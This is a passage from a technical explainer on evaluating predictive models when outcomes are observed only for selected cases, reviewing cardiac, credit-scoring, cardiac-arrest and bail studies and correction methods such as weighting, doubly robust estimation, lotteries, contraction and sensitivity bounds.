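| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

For the model predicting any acute coronary syndrome, the AUROC fell by 0.170 from the first column to the last. Changing the outcome accounts for 0.114 of that, and changing the patients accounts for the other 0.056. If the three foundation models behaved similarly, selection explains a smaller part of their fall than readers would infer from the headline figures.

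The table still shows that anyone who chooses a model by its score on tested patients may choose one that works poorly on untested patients. Among tested patients, the model of any acute coronary syndrome predicted revascularisation best of the Chongqing models. Among untested patients, its performance was close to chance, while the blocked-artery model did well. Untested patients in the lowest tenth of the blocked-artery model's scores had a cardiac event after 2.7% of visits, compared with 30.5% in the highest tenth. For the unstable angina model the order was reversed, with 34.3% in the lowest tenth and 5.7% in the highest.

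That reversal fits the proposed mechanism. About 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the Chongqing training data were unstable angina, the same share as the invisible form in the simulation. But there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the reversal. The unstable angina model apparently learned from data in which heart attacks without unstable angina counted as negative cases. That would train it to give damaged-looking traces low scores, regardless of how doctors chose whom to test. The model also tended to rank catheterised patients in the wrong order for cardiac events (AUROC 0.402).

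### Loans granted without scoring

Lenders can measure the same outcome for people they would normally refuse by lending to them. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, used data from an online lender that had granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. In that sample, 66% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants who had passed the lender's scorecard.

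They trained models on the accepted applicants and evaluated each one on both accepted applicants held out of training and the unscreened sample. They also trained some of the models on rejected applicants, whose labels they had filled in by various methods.

| How the model treated rejected applicants | AUC, accepted | AUC, unscreened | Brier score, accepted | Brier score, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
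| Left them out | 0.730 | 0.801 | 0.183 | 0.209 |
| Labelled them all as defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Labelled a chosen few (the paper's own method) | 0.736 | 0.807 | 0.174 | 0.180 |

For the ordinary model in the first row, the AUC on accepted applicants was too low by 0.071, probably because of range restriction, while the Brier score on the same applicants was too good by 0.026.

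The Brier score was most likely worse for the unscreened borrowers because the model's predicted default probabilities were too low, a calibration error that was not visible among the accepted applicants. Otherwise the score should have improved, because the model ranked borrowers more accurately within the unscreened group and their outcomes were slightly easier to predict from the average alone. A forecast of 66% for every unscreened borrower would score 0.224, while a forecast of 39% for every accepted applicant would score 0.238.

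Performance on accepted applicants was also a poor guide to which model to use. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter slightly improved the AUC on accepted applicants but cut it by 0.121 on the unscreened sample. Across 28 variants of their own method, Kozodoi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.0009 between the models' ranks on the two samples. The AUC on 1,967 borrowers has a standard error of about 0.01, so noise could explain some of the lack of correlation if the variants were about equally good, but it can't explain the 0.121 drop.

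As a substitute, they proposed a measure called "kickout". It compares which known borrowers a model would approve before and after rejected applicants are added to its training data. The measure rises when the retrained model drops borrowers who defaulted and falls when it drops borrowers who repaid. Its ranking of the 28 variants correlated at 0.41 with their ranking on the unscreened sample. Kickout needs no outcomes for rejected applicants, but it assumes that they default more often than accepted ones.

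### A default rate that does not add up

The lender's file contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applicants. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the default rate across the two groups would have been 58%. The unscreened sample's default rate of 66% is too far above that limit to be explained by chance, so the sample cannot represent the same mix of applicants as the file.

A later study by Kozodoi and colleagues suggests a reason. They use the same data, which they describe as loans to customers in Spain between 2013 and 2019, and give the lender's past acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. Accepted applicants make up 69% of the file, so it probably omits many of the people the lender rejected. At an acceptance rate of 30%, an overall default rate of 66% would require about 78% of rejected applicants to default, which is high but possible. The unscreened loans may also come from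 a riskier period, in which case part of the difference between the two samples reflects changing conditions rather than selection by the scorecard.

### Bayesian evaluation

The later study, a 2024 preprint, examines how well a lender could estimate a model's true score without an unscreened sample. The table gives the typical size of the error (the root mean squared error) for three estimation methods, measured against the unscreened sample. The last column refers to the average default rate if the lender accepted the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

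| Way of estimating performance | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Accepted applicants, reweighted | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Kozodoi and colleagues describe the estimates from accepted applicants as overoptimistic. However, these errors are unsigned, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. In the 2019 results from the same data, the AUC estimate was too pessimistic.

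Bayesian evaluation adds the rejected applicants to the test set and fills in their outcomes at random:

1. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, usually from the lender's existing scorecard. This is the prior.
2. Draw a default or a repayment for each of them according to that probability.
3. Calculate the performance measure on accepted and rejected applicants together.
4. Repeat the draws and average the results until the average settles.

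The method restores the right mix of applicants, but its assumptions about the rejected ones all come from the prior. In the 1,000-applicant example, the lender's only model gives group B a 0.2 probability of repaying. Using that as the prior amounts to assuming the 24-world and would give an estimated accuracy of 78.0%, slightly further from the true 72.0% than the 77.7% from the lender's ordinary check. A prior of 0.7 would give exactly 72.0%, but the lender would know to use it only if it had already found the problem.

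It worked much better on the real loans, perhaps because the lender's approval process was fully automated, which makes selection on recorded features more likely.

In the 500-round simulation described in the previous section, the prior came from the model trained on accepted applicants, and Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in the estimated default rate by only about half, from 0.201 to 0.093. Kozodoi and colleagues also damaged the prior on purpose, by flipping some labels at random or shifting all the probabilities up or down, and the method still beat the check on accepted applicants alone. However, that check had badly underestimated defaults in the simulation, so it was easy to beat.

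The tests on real loans produced 100 results by combining four splits of the accepted applicants with 25 resamples of the unscreened loans. All 100 depend on the same 1,967 borrowers, so the paper's tiny p-values provide little evidence of how the method would do at another lender.

Kozodoi and colleagues published the study in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2025. According to the abstract of that version, Bayesian evaluation could raise the expected return by up to 5.76 percentage points per dollar lent (5.67 in the preprint). The gain comes from choosing a better acceptance rate. It is a calculated gain, not a profit that the lender earned, and the preprint bases the calculation on loan sizes and interest rates typical of the American market.

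### Patients who died before anyone could see whether they would recover

After a cardiac arrest, many patients stay in a coma while doctors and families decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it and the patient dies, nobody learns whether that patient would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients from one American hospital. They knew the outcome for 1,068, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

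The other 1,429 patients had no usable outcome. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them before any recovery could show. The remaining 562 had multiple organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so a doctor's decision did not necessarily hide their outcomes.

For these patients, the study used expert opinions collected by Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if life support had continued. Each chose one of seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%. Shen and colleagues turned each range into a number, usually its upper end, and averaged the numbers for each patient.

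They then trained neural networks with a two-part loss. The first part measured errors on patients with known outcomes, with an adjustable extra weight on those who did not recover. The second part measured the squared distance between the network's predictions and the experts' averages for the remaining patients, and its weight in the loss was also adjustable.

| Network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
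|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUROC is almost the same in every row, which is possible because a network could halve every probability without changing its ranking of patients. The Brier score varies, but it is best for the first network, whose estimates for the patients without outcomes are furthest from the experts' opinions. If the experts are roughly right, a hospital relying on these two standard measures would choose a model that is far too optimistic about more than half of its patients.

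### Why the first network was so hopeful

The patient characteristics in the study show where the high predictions come from. In the deepest category of coma, about 63 of the 299 patients with known outcomes recovered, or 21%. About 950 other patients in that category had no usable outcome. A model trained on the known outcomes would apply the 21% to them too. If only 1% of them would have recovered, the recovery rate for the whole category would be about 6%.

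Applying the same calculation to every category of coma gives an average recovery rate of about 41% for the patients without known outcomes, but most of the experts' ratings were 1% or lower. Reweighting barely helped, reducing the average distance from the experts' ratings from 0.405 to 0.390 for a decision-tree model trained on known outcomes.

The other two networks are not obviously better. A forecast of 68% for every patient with a known outcome would have a Brier score of 0.218, better than either network's. The network with the strongest weight on expert opinion came close to the experts' estimates largely by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone, including patients who recovered. It also lowered its predictions for the 225 patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

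No single model could match both groups well, because patients with the same recorded features seem to have had different prospects depending on whether doctors continued treatment. The models used only a few early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and depth of coma, while the doctors had much more information. Adding features might therefore help one model match both groups better.

All of this depends on the experts' guesses, which Shen and colleagues stress are not ground truth. For 686 of the 1,429 patients, the experts disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was above or below 1%. They may also share the pessimism that led other doctors to withdraw treatment, in which case a model that agrees with them would partly reproduce the original error. How the researchers turned ranges into numbers matters much less. Using the lower end of each range raised the first network's average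 distance from the experts from 0.410 to 0.438.

### What each study could observe

| Study | Evidence beyond the ordinary labels | Same outcome in both groups | Scores on labelled cases | Result beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Cardiac events after 65,854 untested visits | No | AUROC 0.740 to 0.770 | AUROC 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Kozodoi and colleagues, 2019 | Repayment of 1,967 unscreened loans | Yes | AUC 0.730, Brier score 0.183 | AUC 0.801, Brier score 0.209 |
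| Shen and colleagues | Expert opinions on 1,429 patients | No | AUROC 0.882, Brier score 0.116 | 0.410 from the experts on average |

The credit data provide the strongest evidence of a hidden gap, because repayment means the same thing for both groups of borrowers and the lender observed it. However, the gap is the smallest, and the default rate in the unscreened sample is unexplained. The gap can make a model look worse as well as better, since the AUC was too low while the Brier score was too good. The two Kozodoi papers count as one piece of evidence because they use the same 1,967 loans.

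The heart study has far more unlabelled cases, and its outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion, so it is good evidence that a model can have a respectable AUROC among tested patients while its ranking of the rest is useless or reversed. It is weaker evidence about the cause. In the cardiac arrest study, nobody can observe the missing outcomes, so the size of the error is uncertain. Its finding about the AUROC is more certain because it does not depend on whether the experts were right. Models with nearly identical AUROCs gave the same patients very different chances of recovery.

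Doctors and a working lender made the selections in these three studies, whereas Chien and colleagues removed repayers themselves in their lending simulation, and Corbin and colleagues removed results in their laboratory-test study. But the three studies are weak evidence of how common such gaps are, because each covers one hospital's patients or one lender's customers, and researchers who suspect a problem are more likely to look for it.

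None of these studies compares expected calibration error or sharpness between labelled and unlabelled cases. The unscreened loans would be enough to test calibration directly. A group that made up 15% of those borrowers would contain about 295 people. The standard error of its default rate would be a little under 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an error half the size of the one in group B.

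## What extra information exposes the gap

The lender's records are identical in the 84-world and the 24-world, so the lender can tell the two worlds apart only with information from outside those records. The cheapest source is the applications of the people it refused, and the most expensive is lending to some of those people.

### Features of the unlabelled cases

Every application led to a decision, so a lender can model its own decisions without missing data, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. The model estimates e(x) = P(S = 1 | x), the chance that an applicant with features x has a label. In the 1,000-applicant example, e(x) is 1 in both bands of group A and 0.2 in group B.

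Inverse probability weighting uses these chances to restore the population's mix. Let L be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The estimated accuracy over all N cases, labelled or not, is:

(1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × Lᵢ / e(xᵢ)

The method works well for the lender described earlier, which accepted all 100 applicants with a 95% chance of repaying and a random 20 of the 100 applicants with a 50% chance. Its model looked 87.5% accurate. The method counts each labelled applicant from the second group five times, so the 10 correct decisions there become 50. Adding the 95 from the first group gives 145 out of 200, or 72.5%, which is the true accuracy.

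The same calculation fails in the 1,000-applicant example. Dividing the 24 correct rejections in group B by 0.2 gives 120, so the estimated accuracy is (660 + 120)/1,000, or 78.0%, when the true figure is 72.0%. The chance of a label in group B was 40% for people who would default and under 7% for people who would repay, so 20% is wrong for both. Dividing the 24 by 0.4 would give 60 correct rejections and the correct accuracy, but the lender can't know the 0.4 without the missing outcomes.

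### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting also goes wrong if the analyst estimates e(x) badly. A doubly robust estimator adds a second model, m(x), which predicts L from the features:

(1/N) × Σ [ m(xᵢ) + (Sᵢ / e(xᵢ)) × (Lᵢ − m(xᵢ)) ]

The first term fills in a predicted value for every case. The second uses the labelled cases to measure the errors in those predictions, and weights the errors to represent the whole population. If either the prediction model or the weighting model is right, the estimate is right on average.

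The table shows this for the lender with 200 applicants. In the second group, the correct chance of a label is 0.2 and the correct value of m(x) is 0.5.

| Chance of a label used | Value of m(x) used | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (right) | 0.5 (right) | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) | 72.5% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 (right) | 0.8 (wrong) | 87.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
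| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.8 (wrong) | 87.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

Ulichney and Coston derive a version for a model that is moved to a new hospital. It averages the predicted loss over the new hospital's patients, then corrects that average with labelled patients from the old one. They fit the supporting models on one part of the data and apply them to another. The remaining bias then depends on products of the models' errors, so it is much smaller than the errors themselves when those are modest.

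Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In the first test, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes and the labelling rule, making older patients sicker and less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its advantage in total error, which also counts random variation, was less clear. Correcting only for the change in patients did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for the missing labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

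The second test used real laboratory results, which exist only if a doctor ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours. For BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, the doubly robust estimate of the model's error was clearly higher than the uncorrected one at two of the three hospitals. The true error is unknown, so neither estimate can be checked against it. The recorded features were demographics, admission details and type of unit, but a doctor who orders a cardiac test is probably also reacting to symptoms, so it is doubtful that selection depended only on the recorded features.

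Ulichney and Coston also simulated what happens when that assumption fails. As an unrecorded variable influenced both labels and outcomes more strongly, every estimator became more biased. Their estimator was among the best when the influence was mild or moderate, but all of them performed poorly when it was strong. In the 1,000-applicant example, the doubly robust estimate is 78.0%, the same as with weighting, because both e(x) and m(x) come from the same 30 labelled members of group B.

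### Labels assigned at random

Suppose the lender draws 12 of the 120 refused applicants by lottery and lends to them. The loan officers may have refused people for unrecorded reasons, but those reasons don't affect the draw. Each of the 120 has the same 10% chance of being drawn, whether or not they would repay. The lender doesn't need to assume that its officers had no private information, because it knows the labelling probability instead of estimating it from past decisions.

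If 84 of the 120 refused applicants would repay, then on average 8.4 of the 12 sampled would. Suppose 8 repay and 4 default. Each of the 12 represents ten refused applicants, so the 4 defaults add 40 correct rejections to the 684 correct decisions already on file. The estimated accuracy is 72.4%, close to the true 72.0%.

With only twelve outcomes, the 95% interval for the repayment rate among the refused applicants is wide, from about 39% to 86%, or 47 to 103 people out of 120. That puts the model's accuracy between 70.1% and 75.7%, compared with 68.4% to 80.4% under the worst-case bounds. The narrower range excludes the 77.7% the lender measured on its labelled cases. But the lender still can't tell whether to lend to group B, because approving the whole group is better than rejecting it only if at least 70 of the 120 would repay, and 70 is well inside the interval.

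The lottery works better as a warning. If the lender sets the threshold at six repayments out of 12, it will be reached about 97% of the time when 84 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and about 1% of the time when only 24 would have.

A more precise estimate requires more loans. To estimate the repayment rate among the refused to within about 10 percentage points, the lender would have to lend to roughly 49 of the 120. For very large pools of refused applicants, the number levels off at about 81 loans, so the method costs a big lender relatively little. Even in the small lottery, the lender has to make the 12 loans before it knows how many of the refused would repay. On average, between three and four of those loans would default if 84 of the 120 would repay, and between nine and ten if only 24 would.

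The lender can use unequal chances as long as it knows them. It could give applicants just below the cutoff a 20% chance of a loan and the riskiest applicants 2%, then weight their outcomes by 5 and 50. It would make fewer bad loans this way, but a single repayment with a weight of 50 can change the estimate a lot. The lender still wouldn't observe outcomes for applicants who have no chance of a loan.

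*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* makes the lender's ordinary decisions partly random. Its method estimates a model's error on rejected applicants by reweighting accepted ones. Apart from a scaling factor, an applicant accepted with probability π gets a weight of (1 − π)/π, which is 19 when π is 5%. To avoid such large weights, the method pools labels collected under all the lender's past policies. If an earlier policy would have accepted the same applicant half the time, the applicant has a 52.5% chance of acceptance under at least one of the two policies, and the weight falls to 0.95/0.525, or about 1.8.

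A lottery's results can still be biased by what happens after the draw. If four of the 12 applicants turn the loan down, the lender has eight outcomes from people who partly selected themselves. Staff can also bias the results by overriding the draw, or by chasing these borrowers harder for payment than they chase other borrowers.

### Where a lottery is unacceptable

A random loan can harm the borrower as well as the lender. A borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record, and the lender made the loan expecting that this might well happen. Small loans limit the harm, but people who can repay 200 euros may not be able to repay 20,000. Affordability rules can also bar lenders from lending to some applicants at random.

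In medicine, whether random testing is acceptable depends mostly on the test. An extra blood test is a minor burden. Random cardiac catheterisation would expose some patients to the risks of an invasive procedure that their doctors see no need for, and randomly withholding it from patients who seem to need it would be worse. No hospital could decide at random whether to continue life support for the cardiac arrest patients in the previous section.

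*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that studying bias in diagnosis may require a dedicated, carefully planned experiment.

### Contraction

Courts can't release defendants at random, but many assign cases to judges almost at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called contraction that uses this near-random assignment. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied it to New York City records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The outcome was failure to appear in court.

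1. Sort the judges by how often they release defendants. The most lenient fifth released 82.9%.
2. Keep only the defendants whom those lenient judges released. Every one of them has an outcome.
3. Rank these defendants by the model's predicted risk and jail them on paper, riskiest first, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges. The second most lenient fifth released 76.3%, so the model has to choose 66 more people to jail per 1,000 defendants.
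4. Count the missed court dates among the defendants still free, and compare the result with what happened under the stricter judges.

The procedure never uses the outcome of a jailed defendant. The second group of judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient group. Jailing the same number of extra people, in the order the model ranked them, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. Following that order could have achieved the judges' 9.9% reduction with a 2.8 percentage point rise in the jail rate instead of 6.6.

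Contraction works only if lenient and strict judges hear comparable cases. If the lenient judges sat where most charges were minor, the people they released would be safer to begin with, and the model would look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same borough, courthouse, month and day of the week, and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judges' leniency. They could not check unrecorded characteristics in the same way.

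The lenient judges must also be no better than the others at spotting hidden risks, or their skill would affect the model's predictions. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the defendants released by the lenient judges and applied it to those released by stricter judges. Predicted and actual rates were similar. This is some evidence against strong hidden selection, at least for the kinds of defendant whom some judges release and others jail.

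Another of their checks is weaker because it compared the main model's predictions with the observed rates among released defendants, and the model had learned from released defendants. The close match they found was therefore to be expected, but they took it as a sign that these defendants had no unusual hidden traits.

Contraction can only make a release policy stricter. The most lenient judges jailed 17.1% of their defendants, whose outcomes are still missing, so the method can't give an AUC or calibration error for the whole population. To study a policy that would also release some jailed defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes using similar defendants who were released. With those estimates, the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. In the worst case, where everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed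 to appear, the reduction was still about 14%.

D'Amour writes that Ben-Michael and colleagues later gave the heuristics used in such evaluations a firmer statistical basis and applied the results to a criminal justice case.

### Ranges from several decision-makers

Random assignment can also narrow the range of possible repayment rates. Suppose applicants in group B go at random to one of two loan officers. The strict officer accepts 20% of applicants, as in the example. Those who are accepted and repay make up 4% of all that officer's applicants, so the worst-case bounds are still 4% and 84%. The lenient officer accepts 60% of applicants, made up of 32% who repay and 28% who default. This officer refuses the other 40%, so the repayment rate must lie between 32% and 72%.

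Both officers see the same mix of people, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. The lenient officer's range lies inside the other. It excludes the model's prediction of 20%, so the lender learns that the model is wrong without making any experimental loans. Chen and colleagues prove that, with no further assumptions about how officers use hidden information, the best available range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit across all decision-makers. Officers who disagree about whom to accept, as well as how many, can narrow it further.

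Chen and colleagues also give a formula for an exact rate. With two officers, it divides the difference in recorded repayments by the difference in acceptances:

(32% − 4%) / (60% − 20%) = 70%

The true rate is 60%. The formula gives the repayment rate among the extra people the lenient officer accepts, which matches the rate for the whole group only if those people are typical of the group. More generally, differences in acceptance between officers must be unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects repayment. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

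They tested both approaches on 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes, simulating ten decision-makers and hiding the outcomes of applicants they rejected. The more the decisions depended on unrecorded information, the more classifiers trained to minimise the worst-case error outperformed ordinary ones. The worst-case classifiers also outperformed those based on the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate. Inverse probability weighting was about as accurate as no correction. Because the decision-makers were simulated, the test doesn't show whether real loan officers differ enough for the method to help.

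### Cases on which everyone agrees

Contraction and these ranges both depend on disagreement. If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, reassigning the applicant changes nothing.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement as information. If a case has less than a 5% chance of receiving a label, their method labels it with the outcome the experts evidently expected. It applies inverse probability weighting to the rest. On the child maltreatment hotline's real records, this made no difference to overall ranking because few calls were clear enough for the method to label. On the altered records, where confident dismissals were correct by construction, the added labels corrected the model's poor ranking of those calls.

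Experts may agree because they share a mistake. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) also simulated this case. Combining expert decisions with recorded outcomes gave the best results in every scenario except the one in which shared bias makes the method fail. In the 1,000-applicant example, the method would make no change to group B, because its applicants have a 20% chance of a label. If the officers had refused the whole group, the method would record 150 defaults, 90 of them false.

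De-Arteaga and colleagues also compare the model of decisions with the model of outcomes. If the outcome model predicts high risk for calls that staff confidently dismiss, either the staff or the model is wrong. This check would not help the lender, because both models rank group B last.

### Limits on hidden influence

When a lender has none of this information, it can still state how different it thinks the unlabelled cases might be and see what follows. Rambachan and colleagues express the limits as multiples of the labelled rate:

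Γ₁ × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | x, S = 0) ≤ Γ₂ × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1)

Setting both multiples to 1 amounts to assuming that selection depends only on recorded features. Wider limits give a range for each performance measure, whereas Bayesian evaluation fills in the missing outcomes using a single assumed set of probabilities.

In some of their simulations, Rambachan and colleagues set the limits at 2/3 and 3/2. For group B, these limits allow between 13% and 30% of the refused applicants to repay, and put the model's accuracy between 76.8% and 78.8%. The true accuracy, 72.0%, is well below that range because the refused applicants would repay at 3.5 times the recorded rate. The result also depends on whether the analyst multiplies the repayment rate or the default rate. Applying the same limits to the default rate gives a wider accuracy range, 74.8% to 80.4%, which still excludes the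 true value.

Asking how large the difference must be before a conclusion changes is often more useful. For the lender, approving all of group B becomes the better policy once more than 57.5% of the refused applicants would repay, which is about 2.9 times the recorded 20%. The lender can then ask whether its officers could have been that badly mistaken. A lottery would help answer this too, since the interval from the 12 random loans corresponds to a multiple between about 2 and 4.3, if we treat the recorded 20% as exact.

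Rambachan and colleagues used this approach on the Australian bank's personal loans. An analysis that ignored hidden influences suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applications than for lower-income ones. They calculated the "breakdown" level of hidden influence at which this difference would disappear, and left readers to judge whether that level is plausible. Changing the assumed limits also changed which applicants the researchers' own risk scores rated as safe, enough to affect who might get a loan.

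A second outcome that is available for everyone, such as Rambachan and colleagues' example of default on another credit product, can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose 75% of the 120 refused applicants kept up payments on a credit card elsewhere, and the card and the loan had the same outcome for 90% of group B's borrowers. If that agreement also holds for the refused applicants, their repayment rate on the loan can differ from 75% by at most 10 points. Between 78 and 102 of them would then have repaid, which puts the model's accuracy between 70.2% and 72.6%. The lender can check the agreement only among its borrowers, and it may be lower among the refused, since people who would struggle with a large loan may still manage a card.

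| Method | Added information | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Features of unlabelled cases | Selection on recorded features, and some chance of a label for every kind of case | Hidden influences bias it, and very small chances make it unstable |
| Doubly robust estimation | Features of unlabelled cases | The same, with at least one of its two models right | Hidden influences bias it too |
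| Random labels | Outcomes for a random sample of unlabelled cases | Everyone drawn gets a label | Cost, possible harm, and wide intervals from small samples |
| Contraction | Decisions by people who differ in leniency | Comparable caseloads, and lenient decision-makers no better at spotting hidden risks | Covers only policies stricter than the most lenient decision-maker's |
| Ranges from several decision-makers | Who decided each case | Random assignment that affects the outcome only through selection | Ranges can stay wide |
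| Exact formula for several decision-makers | Who decided each case | As above, with differences in acceptance unrelated to hidden influences on the outcome | Often implausible, and hard to estimate |
| Expert agreement | Near-unanimous refusals | The experts are right when they agree | Turns a shared mistake into a label |
| Second outcome | A related outcome for everyone | Equal agreement with the label in both groups | Nobody can check the agreement among unlabelled cases |
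| Limits on hidden influence | A judgement about how much unlabelled cases differ | The true difference lies within the limits | Limits that are too tight give a precise but wrong range |
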